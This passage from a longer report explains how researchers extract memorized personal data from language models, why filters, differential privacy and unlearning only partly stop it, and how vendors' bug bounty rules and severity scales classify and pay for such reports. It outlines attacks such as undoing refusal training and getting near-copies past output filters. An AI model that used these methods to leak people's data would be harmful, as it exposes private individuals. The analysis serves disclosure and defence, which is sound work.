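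Filters for personal information can recognize an email address by its format, but a sentence about someone's illness has no such format. A study covered in More's thesis found sensitive information in more than 70% of the conversations it examined between people and chatbots. Detection tools often missed this information, for instance in medical histories and job applications. This matters for current models because some of their training data comes from users, as OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-5.6. Nazare and colleagues add that existing methods of scrubbing personal information scale poorly to huge collections of uncurated text.

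A stricter filter would catch more, but it would also delete the phone numbers of hospitals and public offices, which users may reasonably want.

### Refusals and output filters

Developers can train a finished model to refuse requests for personal information, but the memorized text stays in the weights. Nasr and colleagues showed with ChatGPT that attackers can undo such training.

An output filter, which runs outside the model, compares each answer with an index of protected text and blocks the answer if a long enough stretch matches. It stops a verbatim copy whatever prompt produced it, so it is more robust than a ban on one prompt. However, it can miss near-copies, and changing one word in every sentence could be enough to get past it. In the Gemma 3 tests, approximate memorization was on average about 24 times as common as exact memorization, so a filter that looked only for exact matches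 would have missed most of the memorized text. *PrivacyGuard* likewise found more extraction from the Enron emails when it accepted near matches.

Personal details raise a further problem for filters because they are short. A filter that looks for runs of 50 tokens will miss Quillfeather's phone number unless the model also reproduces a long piece of the surrounding text, while one that looks for runs of five tokens will block ordinary phrases. A vendor could block her number specifically, but only after someone learns that the model can print it. None of these filters helps with open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computers can leave the filter out.

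### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Suppose that *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ by one record, and *M* is a training procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

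The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that exceed the limit.

Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters, this way from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ at most about one in nine billion. At each step, the training software limited the influence of each sequence of text and then added random noise. Since *e*² is about 7.4, including a particular sequence can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, plus δ. If one sequence contains Quillfeather's number, and a model trained without that sequence would print the number once in 10 million attempts, training with it could raise the rate to at most about 7.4 in 10 million.

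Google tested VaultGemma, which it trained with differential privacy, on roughly a million samples of training text and detected no memorization. The earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, all showed some.

However, the guarantee covers only a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a person's details may appear in many sequences. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. By the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14. The guarantee then limits the increase in probability to a factor of about 1.2 million, so the one-in-10-million chance could rise to about 12%. This is a worst case, and the actual risk may be far lower. But for a signature that appears in several hundred messages, the formal guarantee provides practically no protection.

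Differential privacy also made VaultGemma much less capable. It scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Some developers apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which takes less compute, but Google warns that this doesn't protect text the model has already memorized.

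### Unlearning

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reproduces particular information. Model editing, a related approach, changes selected weights directly. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) collected 3,333 email addresses, 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 web addresses from The Pile, and used extraction attacks to find which of them open models would reveal. It then used what the attacks showed about memorization to edit the models.

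Editing a model to remove information is much cheaper than training a new one, but the developer has to know what to remove, and a failed attack may just have used the wrong prompt. Luo and colleagues point out that if a model guesses an address from someone's name, editing treats the guess as a stored record and may leave the pattern that produced it in the model. Nazare and colleagues cite research in which information deleted in English usually survived word for word in Spanish or Chinese. A vendor that retested only the original prompt could wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

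### Is memorization a known issue?

A vendor can block a prompt within days, as OpenAI did after the Dropbox report. Removing the memorized text from the model takes far longer. The dependable way is to delete the text from the training data and train a new model, or to replace the old model with one that was not trained on it. Even that is an incomplete fix for open-weight models, because people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

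Vendors can reject new reports as a known issue because they already know that models memorize training data and they can't fix it quickly. This argument is strongest when a researcher reuses a published method, since engineers learn nothing new about why the model prints phone numbers from seeing one more. Similarly, a conventional bug bounty program normally pays once for a missing permission check, however many customers' orders it exposes.

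Paying for each record would also create a bad incentive to extract more records. At a hypothetical $100 for each of the 1,455 outputs in which Nasr and colleagues found contact details, OpenAI would have owed them $145,500 for an attack that cost $200.

The reply is that the vendor may know about memorization without knowing about this record. Quillfeather is just as exposed even though researchers described the problem in 2020, and the vendor can't block her number until someone reports it. Memorization also differs from known issues in ordinary software, which are normally waiting for a fix. If an ordinary flaw returns after it is fixed, a report of it can count as new. Memorization could remain a known issue for as long as the model is in service, so a vendor that applied the known-issue rule strictly could reject every extraction report, even one that revealed passwords from a private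 source.

The reply is a good argument for accepting the report and protecting the person, but a weaker one for paying a bounty, because a new victim doesn't necessarily mean a new flaw. The known-issue rule shouldn't apply to a report that shows a particular defence failing. Engineers can act on a report that a deleted record comes back when someone asks in Spanish, or that private email turns up in a model that was supposed to be trained only on public pages. If a report only shows a second phone number from the same prompt, all they can do is block that number.

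## Which bug bounty programs accept training data extraction?

Few bug bounty programs mention training data extraction in their rules, and those that do set different conditions. In criteria from October 2023, Google accepted it if the extracted text was sensitive and not public. Meta invites reports of it without stating either condition. OpenAI (2026) gave it no category in its Safety Bug Bounty. 0DIN, a Mozilla program that pays for flaws in other companies' models, offers a reward for it on its *AI Bug Bounty* page but leaves it out of its terms. The Russian technology company Yandex covers leaks of other users' conversations in its *AI / ML Security* rules but has no entry for memorized text.

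| Program | Version of the rules | What they cover | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Abuse program | October 2023, same wording in March 2025 | Extraction that leaks "sensitive, non-public information" | Excludes public or nonsensitive text |
| Google, AI program | October 2025 | "Sensitive data exfiltration" | Unclear whether memorized text counts |
| Meta | April 2026 | Being able to "leak or extract training data" | Must be a privacy or security issue |
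| OpenAI, security program | April 2023, same exclusion in 2025 | Security flaws, with no training data category | Excludes the content of responses unless there is an additional security impact |
| OpenAI, safety program | March 2026 | OpenAI's own proprietary information | Considers other flaws case by case |
| 0DIN, bounty page | December 2026 | "Exfiltration of training data", as high severity | Missing from the list in the October 2026 terms |
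| Yandex | September 2025 | Other users' dialog history and internal configuration | Excludes disclosures that the model made up |

### Rules that name training data

Google's criteria for AI bugs, published on October 26, 2023, accepted reports of training data extraction if the extracted text was both sensitive and non-public (Google, 2023). Google defined the attack as reconstructing, word for word, training examples that contain sensitive information, and it excluded "nonsensitive/public information". An unpublished memo about parking spaces would not qualify because it contains nothing sensitive, nor would a person's phone number if it came from a public mailing-list archive.

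It is hard for an outsider to show that extracted text is non-public. Nasr and colleagues proved that ChatGPT was printing training data by matching its output to text from the public web. The passages they verified were therefore public, and would have been out of scope if they had come from a Google model. Private text isn't in any collection a researcher can search, so the researcher would need other evidence, such as the model printing part of their own private correspondence. Google could check a report against its training data, but it doesn't promise to do so in the criteria.

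Google mistakenly wrote that training data extraction is "also called membership inference". This could matter to a researcher with a finding like NIST's example of the rare-disease study. The heading suggests that Google would accept the finding, but the detailed rules cover only attacks that reconstruct information, which membership inference does not do. The researcher could still submit it under a general clause for unlisted flaws.

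The same wording appears in the March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Google had put extraction in its program for *abuse risks*, which it distinguishes from security vulnerabilities. Google defines a vulnerability as a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent to a feature, so Google keeps the feature and adds protections against people exploiting it at scale. Memorization fits the description of an abuse risk fairly well, since vendors can filter it more easily than remove it.

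The abuse program also rewards general methods over single cases. In one of Google's examples, a technique for posting large numbers of fake reviews on Google Maps without detection qualifies, but a report that one business has fake ratings does not. By the same logic, a prompt that extracts private records in bulk would make a stronger report than a single leaked record.

Two general exclusions could still disqualify a report about sensitive, non-public text. Google doesn't pay for issues it already knows about. It also excludes harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already make possible, such as getting a harmful answer that is available online.

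In the April 2026 version of its scope page, Meta asks for reports of "integral privacy or security issues" in its large language models. Its example is leaking or extracting training data through tactics such as model inversion, which means reconstructing the data from a model's outputs. Meta doesn't require the data to be sensitive or non-public.

Nazare and colleagues extracted phone numbers from Llama 3.2, a Meta model. Google's criteria would exclude these numbers because they came from public web pages. The literal wording of Meta's invitation includes them, provided that the model had memorized them and hadn't produced them by chance.

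Meta still might not pay. It decides how serious each risk is and may give nothing for a minor one. On the same page, it explains that names, usernames and anything a person has shared publicly count as public information on Facebook. A reviewer could apply the same reasoning to a phone number from a public website. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a study of AI vendors' reporting rules, quotes a Meta guideline that reduces the payout when "assets are intentionally scrapable". If Meta applied this guideline to training data, it would likely reduce the payout for text from public websites.

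Meta's policy on repeat reports is more favorable to extraction. Meta normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, but it may also pay for a later report showing that the flaw remains or is more serious than Meta first judged. A researcher who got past a new filter on memorized text could use that exception.

### Google's separate AI program

Google announced a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program on October 6, 2025, in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). The program covers issues in which interaction with a language model or other generative system is integral to the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Training data extraction fits that definition because the attack consists of prompts. It isn't among the categories the magazine names, which are rogue actions, sensitive data exfiltration,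 phishing enablement and model theft, but the magazine presents these as a partial list.

The closest match is sensitive data exfiltration, though the fit is uncertain. Exfiltration usually means taking data from somewhere the attacker has no right to read, such as a victim's inbox. OpenAI uses the word this way in its safety program, for attacks in which hidden instructions make a person's AI agent leak that person's data. Memorized text, however, comes from the model's weights, and extracting it doesn't involve breaking into an account.

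If Google interprets the category narrowly, most extraction reports would have to qualify in some other way. If it interprets the category broadly, the data must still be sensitive, and a reviewer would probably ask whether it was already public. The 2023 wording is therefore only weak evidence of what Google accepts now, though it is good evidence of what Google accepted until 2025.

Whether a finding is classified as abuse or security now matters less for payment. SecurityWeek reports that a single panel now reviews all rewards and pays the highest amount available under either the abuse or the security table.

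### OpenAI's exclusion of model responses

OpenAI launched its security bounty in April 2023 with a rule that seems to exclude most extraction reports, because memorized text appears in a model's responses. TechTarget reported that issues with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope" unless they had an additional security impact. OpenAI asked people to report model safety issues through a separate form because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Piao and colleagues quote a similar exclusion from the policy they analyzed in 2025.

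Some extracted text could meet the exception. TechTarget notes that exposed API keys, which give software access to a paid service, were in scope. If a model printed a working key from its training data, the researcher could name the system it gives access to. Quillfeather's phone number doesn't give access to any system, so the harm would be to Quillfeather's privacy and the exception would probably not apply.

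OpenAI's reason describes memorization in general well, but it doesn't fit every extraction report. The gap Breitenbach and Wood found in the filter on repeated words was a discrete bug, and OpenAI closed it within days. OpenAI accepted their report even though its bounty rules, read strictly, would have excluded the output as response content.

OpenAI (2025) made a similar distinction in its November 2025 policy on CVE identifiers, the public reference numbers for software flaws. The policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality of data, but not safety problems in a model's behavior or content. Training data extraction could count as either. A flaw in ChatGPT would rarely get an identifier anyway, because OpenAI generally doesn't assign them to problems on its own servers.

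OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched on March 25, 2026, doesn't mention training data or personal information that a model has memorized. It looks like a better place for extraction reports because it accepts safety and abuse issues that don't count as security vulnerabilities, but OpenAI lists only three areas: risks from AI agents, OpenAI's proprietary information, and the integrity of accounts and the platform.

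Some training data could count as proprietary information under OpenAI's rules. That category covers model output that reveals proprietary information related to reasoning, as well as flaws that expose other OpenAI secrets. If a model printed unpublished examples that OpenAI's staff had written to train it, the researcher could argue that these belonged to the company. That argument would be much harder to make for a web page or a stranger's email. The rules therefore offer a clearer route for reporting a leak of OpenAI's own secrets than for reporting Quillfeather's phone number, even if the number came from a private mailbox.

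OpenAI will also consider unlisted flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A leaked home address could meet the first condition, but the resident may never have used ChatGPT, so OpenAI would have to interpret "user harm" broadly. The second condition resembles OpenAI's 2023 objection. A report of a gap in a filter would meet it more easily than a report that a model has memorized personal information.

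OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks that return information people can easily find with a search engine, much as Google excluded public data.

The two OpenAI programs also overlap. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the safety program follows the security program's rules, with several additions, and that staff may move reports between them. The highest rewards go to severe, consistently reproducible issues submitted with clear recommended fixes. This favors a prompt that reliably makes a model diverge over one that produced a person's address once.

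### Rules written for other kinds of leaks

Yandex's rules, dated September 23, 2025, cover all its services that use generative models. Their examples of information disclosure include retrieving another person's dialog history with a prompt and extracting internal details such as the model's weights. The rules also cover training data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data, but they do not list training data extraction.

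A memorized conversation might still qualify. If Yandex trained a model on users' chats and a researcher prompted it to print one, the researcher would have obtained a third party's dialog history. That matches Yandex's example, even though the text came from the weights rather than a database. Yandex has no equivalent category for a memorized web page. It also excludes hallucinations that only simulate a disclosure of sensitive data, so the researcher would have to show that the chat was real.

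Amazon adds AI products and flaws to its ordinary rules with little explanation, according to Piao and colleagues. They quote Amazon's view that issues such as hallucinations may only concern responsible AI use, with "no clear application security impact". A real phone number that a model repeats from its training data isn't a hallucination, but Amazon could treat it the same way unless the report showed how it affected a product's security.

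Anthropic is more welcoming. Piao and colleagues count it among nine vendors that actively support AI reports and quote its invitation to report any model safety concerns in Claude. The invitation is broad enough to include memorized personal information, but the quoted wording doesn't mention training data or a reward. Anthropic has also expanded its bounty program to improve the safeguards on its models, so a researcher who showed that a safeguard failed to block personal information would have a better case than one who showed only that the model had memorized it.

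### Reporting to 0DIN instead of the vendor

0DIN pays researchers for flaws in widely used models and then contacts the affected company. The June 2026 version of its *Program Scope* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. It also lists xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.2, so a researcher can seek a reward for a flaw in Grok without going through xAI.

*0Din*, Mozilla's August 2024 introduction to the program, named training data leakage as one of three examples of flaws the program covered. Mozilla described it as extracting sensitive information from the data used to build the AI. Mozilla said rewards ranged from low to high but didn't give training data leakage a severity rating.

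By June 2026, 0DIN's scope page listed five kinds of model flaw: disclosure of the model's weights, manipulation of its content, escape from its code interpreter, jailbreaks, and extraction of its hidden instructions. It did not list training data leakage. 0DIN's terms, updated on October 2, 2026, give the same five as examples. In November, 0DIN's "About" page named an interpreter jailbreak where the 2024 introduction had named training data leakage.

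The bounty page still offered a reward for extraction on December 4, 2026. 0DIN lists "Exfiltration of training data, RAG sources, or sensitive context" under high severity. RAG sources are documents that a system looks up while answering. The terms don't resolve the conflict, because the five flaws are only examples and 0DIN refers readers to "Scope" on its website for newer information. That could mean the Program Scope page, which omits training data, or the "Bounty Scope" section of the bounty page, which includes it.

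0DIN recommends that researchers send a short summary before doing the full write-up, and promises to say within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and what the reward is likely to be.

Memorization meets 0DIN's requirement that a model flaw be in the model and not in the software around it. 0DIN also requires the flaw to be original, non-public and present in the latest generation of models, which is harder to satisfy. Repeating the published "poem" attack on GPT-3.5 would meet none of those last three requirements.

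0DIN's confidentiality terms could also delay publication of findings about memorized text for a long time. 0DIN publishes a model flaw only once it decides that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models, and a researcher who signs a contract must keep the details confidential until then. Nasr and colleagues, who reported directly to OpenAI, published after 90 days.

### How common these rules are

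Most AI companies have no published rule on training data. Piao and colleagues studied 264 vendors from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research company. They looked for each vendor's reporting rules on its website, on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt files, where websites publish security contacts. They found a policy or contact for 168 vendors and nothing for the other 96. About 40% of the vendors ran a program that paid for reports.

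Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split the relevant text into 422 passages and coded each by theme, such as which flaws the vendor accepted and why it excluded others. To check the method, two of them independently coded the same 100 passages. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

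The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded the flaws closest to training data extraction, with jailbreaking and hallucination for comparison.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Inference | 4 | 1 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

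Few vendors mentioned data leakage or inference attacks, but those that did usually accepted them. Even if the six mentions of data leakage came from six different vendors, they would be only about 2% of the sample. The labels are also broad, so some of the mentions may have nothing to do with memorized text. A policy like Google's, which accepts extraction of private data and excludes extraction of public data, could count as both an acceptance and an exclusion. Model extraction means stealing the model itself, not its training data, and vendors have an obvious interest in paying for reports of such theft.

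These counts describe written rules, not decisions on actual reports. Another 115 vendors accepted reports without mentioning or excluding AI flaws, and some may be willing to fix such flaws or reward reports of them. For example, the coding tool Cursor fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through its AI agent, although its policy didn't mention AI. Of these 115 vendors, 49 used platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, where researchers can file a report under an AI category even if the vendor's rules don't include one. The study covers policy changes only up to August 2025, before Google's AI program and OpenAI's safety program began.

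Vendors were most consistent when a rule described the harm instead of the technique. They accepted 91% of the flaws defined as violations of a security goal, such as unauthorized access to data. Piao and colleagues cite this to support the view that a leak of sensitive user data deserves a reward whatever caused it. They contrast this view with OpenAI's position that model flaws don't suit a bounty because engineers can't fix them directly.

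Training data extraction is hard to classify because the result can look like unauthorized access to data, while the technique looks like a jailbreak. A reviewer might object for the same reasons that vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the problem wasn't reproducible, and two said they couldn't patch it. All of these objections could apply to a single public phone number obtained with a lucky prompt, but very few apply to a repeatable method that gets private records past a specific filter.

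Bug bounty rules have also lagged behind research. About a quarter of the AI security papers at four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 covered attacks that steal a model or reconstruct its training data. Google and Microsoft were the first vendors in the study to explicitly accept reports of such attacks, in 2023.

It can also be unclear which company should receive a report. Suppose an online shop runs a chatbot on another company's model, and the chatbot prints Quillfeather's number. The shop can filter the output, but only the model's developer can remove the number from the weights. The developer is also more likely to have a relevant rule, since 48% of model providers in the study mentioned AI flaws, compared with 17% of other vendors. But the researcher may not know whose model the shop uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies like the shop forward such reports to the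 model provider or disclose which AI services they depend on.

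## How sensitive must the leaked data be, and what is it worth?

Microsoft publishes the most detailed test of how serious a training data leak is, based mainly on how confidential the data was. Reconstructing a confidential record rates Important, the second-highest of four levels, while reconstructing public text rates Low. For Copilot, its AI assistant, Microsoft pays $4,000 for a complete report of an Important leak and nothing for a Low one. Under its former rules, Google also checked whether the data was sensitive and non-public before considering how much harm the leak could do. Neither company makes clear how it would treat a stranger's personal details from a public web page.

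### Microsoft's severity scale

The table shows how Microsoft rates the four kinds of flaw that reveal something about training data. The ratings come from its severity classification for AI systems, which is undated. This version is probably from September 2025 or later, because it lacks a category that Microsoft removed from its bounty tables that month to match the classification.

| Flaw | What the attacker learns | Highly Confidential or Confidential data | General data | Public data |
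|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data reconstruction | The content of individual records | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Attribute inference | Missing details of a partly known record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Membership inference | Whether particular records were in the data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference | A sensitive fact about the dataset as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |

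Training data extraction falls under reconstruction. Microsoft's example of property inference is working out what proportion of the records belong to a sensitive class.

Membership inference probably rates lower because the attacker must already have the record. That reasoning doesn't fit NIST's rare-disease example, where membership itself reveals the diagnosis. Under Microsoft's table, that finding would rate Moderate at most. A researcher could ask for an Important rating because the diagnosis the attacker learned is a sensitive attribute.

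Among flaws that work by inference, Microsoft gives a Critical rating only to the theft of a model's confidential architecture or weights, so no leak of training data qualifies. But its separate classification for online services gives a Critical rating to a missing access check that exposes another customer's sensitive data. The same customer record would rate Critical if it leaked from a database but Important if a model printed it. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that someone who exploits a missing check can often choose whose record to read, whereas a model prints only what it has memorized.

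### Accuracy, and whether the attacker needed the model

Microsoft counts an inference flaw only if an attacker can obtain "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy". It gives no figure, but because the wording concerns what an attacker could achieve, one correct detail among many invented ones may not be enough. An attacker who picked a phone number at random from the lists that Luo and colleagues generated would almost certainly get a useless one, so a reviewer could reasonably reject a report based on them. In the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, by contrast, most of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information did contain real details.

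In Microsoft's example of reconstruction, the copy also "would not have been possible without access to the model". This condition would exclude text the user had pasted into the prompt, and probably also a work email address that anyone could guess from a colleague's address.

The condition is unlikely to be a strict requirement. People can copy a public web page without a model, so a strict rule would leave little use for Microsoft's Low rating for reconstructed public data. Microsoft also describes its examples as illustrative. A reviewer could still use the condition to judge how much the model helped the attacker.

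### Which data counts as confidential?

The AI classification borrows its data classes from the one for online services, which is also undated. Microsoft defines four.

| Class | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Highly Confidential | The most critical business data, whose disclosure would cause significant business harm | Payment data, customer data, software tokens |
| Confidential | Sensitive business data, whose disclosure would cause moderate business harm | Confidential source code, business account data |
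| General | Business data not meant for public consumption | Media files that people can view under a confidentiality agreement, a zip code not associated with an individual |
| Public | Data designed for public consumption | Open source code, announced financial reports |

Microsoft wrote these definitions for business data, and they measure harm to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers. Marta Quillfeather may not be any of these. If Microsoft trained a model on the mailing-list archive that contains her signature, her phone number wouldn't fit any class well. The Public class is the closest, because she posted the number where anyone could read it, but "designed for public consumption" describes a press release better than an email signature.

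Microsoft classifies a zip code as General data if it isn't associated with an individual, which suggests that a named person's address belongs in a higher class. But it also classifies real-time location data as General, even though that can reveal more about someone than an address does. Elsewhere in the same document, Microsoft rates a leak of usernames or email addresses through an external interface as Moderate. That entry concerns finding out who has an account, not memorized text, but it shows that Microsoft doesn't consider email addresses harmless. The company can also make exceptions case by case.

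Microsoft's Public class is narrower than the public information that Google excluded. Suppose thieves post a stolen customer list on a forum, and a company's web crawler copies it into the training data. Anyone can read the list, so Google could have excluded it as public. But the list wasn't designed for public consumption, so Microsoft could still class it as Highly Confidential.

### What Microsoft pays

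Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays for these flaws under the heading "Inferential Information Disclosure". Microsoft offers much more for the most serious findings in the same category in its business applications, Dynamics 365 and Power Platform. It last revised both reward tables on October 20, 2026.

| Severity | Copilot, Complete report | Copilot, Not Complete | Business applications, Complete report | Business applications, Not Complete |
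|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $8,000 | $800 | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Important | $4,000 | $400 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Moderate | $1,000 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Low | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

No training data leak rates Critical, so a researcher can normally expect at most $4,000 for Copilot and $20,000 for the business applications. Microsoft can pay more at its discretion.

In the Copilot program, a Critical access control failure pays $20,000, five times as much as an Important leak from a model. In the business applications, the access control failure pays only $12,000, less than the leak from the model. (Microsoft adds 50% or 100% for certain flaws that cross from one customer's environment into another's.) The two tables therefore don't show that Microsoft generally values memorized data less than data taken from a database.

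The number of records doesn't affect the rating either. If a submission qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays only the highest. A report with a thousand confidential records would normally earn the same $4,000 as a report with one, so researchers have little financial reason to keep extracting after the first.

Microsoft has offered bounties for leaks of general data from Copilot only since February 2025, when its *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* announced payments of up to $5,000 for Moderate flaws. The current table offers $1,000 for this category. Microsoft's bounty program for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, paid nothing for Moderate findings. It ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and was open only to participants in a hacking event.

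### Complete reports and excluded flaws

An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount. Microsoft (2026) began sorting reports into Complete and Incomplete on October 20, replacing several levels of report quality. A Complete report needs clear steps to reproduce the flaw, a reliable and minimal demonstration, an account of what an attacker could achieve, and technical analysis that covers the root cause as far as possible. Microsoft judges completeness on the first submission, so evidence added later may not restore the full payment. Even a low-quality report of an Important leak earned $1,250 under the April 2026 version of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, but it would now earn $400.

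Since a chatbot's answers vary, a researcher could show how reliably a prompt extracts training data by running it 200 times and reporting how often it succeeds. Microsoft also asks for the ID of the Copilot conversation, which should help reviewers find the original output.

Even a Complete report can fail for other reasons. The Copilot program tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. If Copilot printed a web page that an OpenAI model had memorized, Microsoft could attribute the flaw to OpenAI, whose bounty rules have no category for training data. The $4,000 award seems more likely for private data that Microsoft used to train a model. Microsoft also says that flaws already known to the wider security community typically earn nothing, so a published extraction method might not qualify.

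### What Google pays

Under the March 2025 version of Google's former rules, a reviewer first checked that the extracted data was sensitive and non-public, then rated the attack's impact and probability as high, medium or low. An attack rated high on both could earn up to $13,337. An attack rated high on one and medium on the other earned between $3,133.70 and $5,000, and one rated medium on both earned $1,337. An attack rated low on both earned public credit but no money.

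Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, and the number of users at risk. Probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand and whether the victim was likely to notice. Extraction should rate high on probability, since a common form requires only an ordinary account, and victims have no way of knowing that a model has printed their details to a stranger.

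This scale paid more for methods that put many people at risk. A researcher who needed thousands of attempts to extract a single private record might have earned a few hundred dollars or nothing, while one who found a prompt that reliably printed customers' records might have earned the maximum. Google's reward panel could also treat one report as several bugs, or combine closely related reports into a single reward.

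Google's separate AI program, launched in October 2025, offers up to $15,000 for sensitive data exfiltration from its flagship and standard products, and up to $10,000 for other products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Flagship products include Gemini Apps, and standard ones include AI Studio, Google's service for developers. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise the program's top payment from $20,000 to $30,000. If Google accepts memorized text as exfiltration, the maximum is slightly higher than under the old rules, though a typical payment could be much smaller.

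Published totals don't show whether Google has paid for training data extraction alone. By October 2025 it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products, according to SecurityWeek. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an AI hacking event in Tokyo that brought in more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or roughly $5,700 per report. The review doesn't break the rewards down by type of flaw. Companies and researchers may have kept individual payments private.

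### Four examples

The table applies Microsoft's current scale and Google's (2023) sensitivity test to four hypothetical text outputs from a model, each of which the researcher can prove came from the model's training data. The payments shown are for a Complete report about Copilot, provided that Microsoft accepts responsibility for the model.

| Extracted text | Likely Microsoft rating | Microsoft payment | Google's 2023 test |
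|---|---|---|---|
| Quillfeather's business signature, from a public archive | Low | $0 | Excluded as public |
| A home address, from a web page since deleted | Anywhere from Low to Important | $0 to $4,000 | Sensitive, but perhaps still public |
| A working password, from a public code repository | Important or Low | $4,000 or $0 | Sensitive, but probably public |
| A record from a private customer dataset | Important | $4,000 | Accepted |

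The signature is the weakest finding. Anyone can find it in the archive, so the model hasn't given the attacker anything new.

The home address is harder to assess because neither company says at what point it judges whether data is public. The page was public when the crawler copied it, but by the time of the report the model may be the only easy source. If copies remain in web archives, the case for a reward is weaker. Microsoft would also have to classify personal data that doesn't belong to its business, and the payment depends on that classification.

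The password resembles the software tokens that Microsoft lists as Highly Confidential, since both give access to a system. However, it came from public code, and open source code is an example of Public data. The password could do far more damage than a phone number, but Google would probably have excluded it because an attacker could have taken it from the repository. Its owner can make the leak harmless by changing the password, so telling them is more urgent than settling the severity rating. If the password opened one of the vendor's own systems, the researcher might have a stronger claim under the rules for ordinary security flaws.

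The customer record passes both tests because Microsoft lists customer data as Highly Confidential and Google would have accepted it as sensitive and non-public. Still, Google could have paid anywhere from nothing to $13,337, depending on how easily the attack worked and how many customers it threatened.

### Should public data be excluded?

Vendors have a good argument for excluding public data. If a phone number is on a website, an attacker can look it up there, and removing it from the model won't remove it from the site. Google used the same reasoning when it excluded harmful answers that were already available online. Much training data comes from the public web, so a program that paid for every public detail could receive an almost endless supply of reports.

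Public information can still do harm when someone gathers it in bulk, brings it back after deletion, or moves it out of context. Google's abuse rules cover the first of these harms. In one example, an app lets people check which of their contacts use it. Google calls this a feature, but without a limit on lookups it becomes an abuse risk, because spammers could use it to build a large database. Microsoft similarly rates username discovery as Important if the service doesn't limit the number of requests or doesn't log them.

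The comparison is imperfect because a person's use of an app isn't usually public. Models are also a poor tool for collecting public contact details. The attack on ChatGPT cost only about 14 cents for each output that contained a phone number or email address, but ordinary web-scraping software could probably collect these more cheaply, without invented ones mixed in. The researchers also couldn't choose whose details they got. The risk would be greater if a model could reliably assemble one person's employer, address and daily routine from separate pages.

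A stronger objection to the exclusion is that a model can still reveal information after it has been deleted from the web. Suppose a club removed Quillfeather's home address from its website after someone threatened her. A model trained before the removal may keep printing the address for as long as it is in service. It would then be wrong to say that the model revealed nothing new, since the person who threatened her might have no other way to find the address.

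Severity is harder to score when the harm is that personal information appears outside its original context. The person whose software project contact details came out of GPT-2 had a reasonable complaint, even though the details were still online. But an attacker could get the same phone number from the project's page, so it is unclear how severe to rate the leak.

The exclusion is therefore reasonable for text that an ordinary search still finds, but not for text that has disappeared from the web. Vendors could fix this by asking whether the information was easy to find when the researcher reported it, rather than whether it had ever been public. Researchers would then need to show that the text was genuine and no longer easy to find, which would be difficult without an archived copy.

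### How would the ChatGPT finding score?

Nasr and colleagues reported their attack to OpenAI before Microsoft launched its AI bounty on October 12, 2023, and before Google published its bounty criteria two weeks later. The scores below are for an identical attack on a Microsoft or Google model.

On Microsoft's scale, the attack would easily meet the accuracy requirement, because the team confirmed long exact matches. But the matches came from public web data, so the finding would probably be rated Low and earn $0. The contact details are the best argument for a higher rating. If Microsoft classed them as General data, the finding would be rated Moderate and earn $1,000 from the current Copilot program, though it would have earned nothing before February 2025. The team searched datasets collected earlier, not live pages, so some of the details may also have disappeared from the web by 2023.

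An Important rating would require evidence of confidential data, which the team's search of public datasets couldn't provide.

Google's criteria would have excluded the verified text because it was public, so the attack would have earned no reward. Without that exclusion, it would have earned at least $3,133.70 and possibly as much as $13,337. Its probability was high, since it needed only a cheap prompt and the people affected wouldn't have noticed. Its impact was arguably medium or high, because it exposed the personal details of at least dozens of people.

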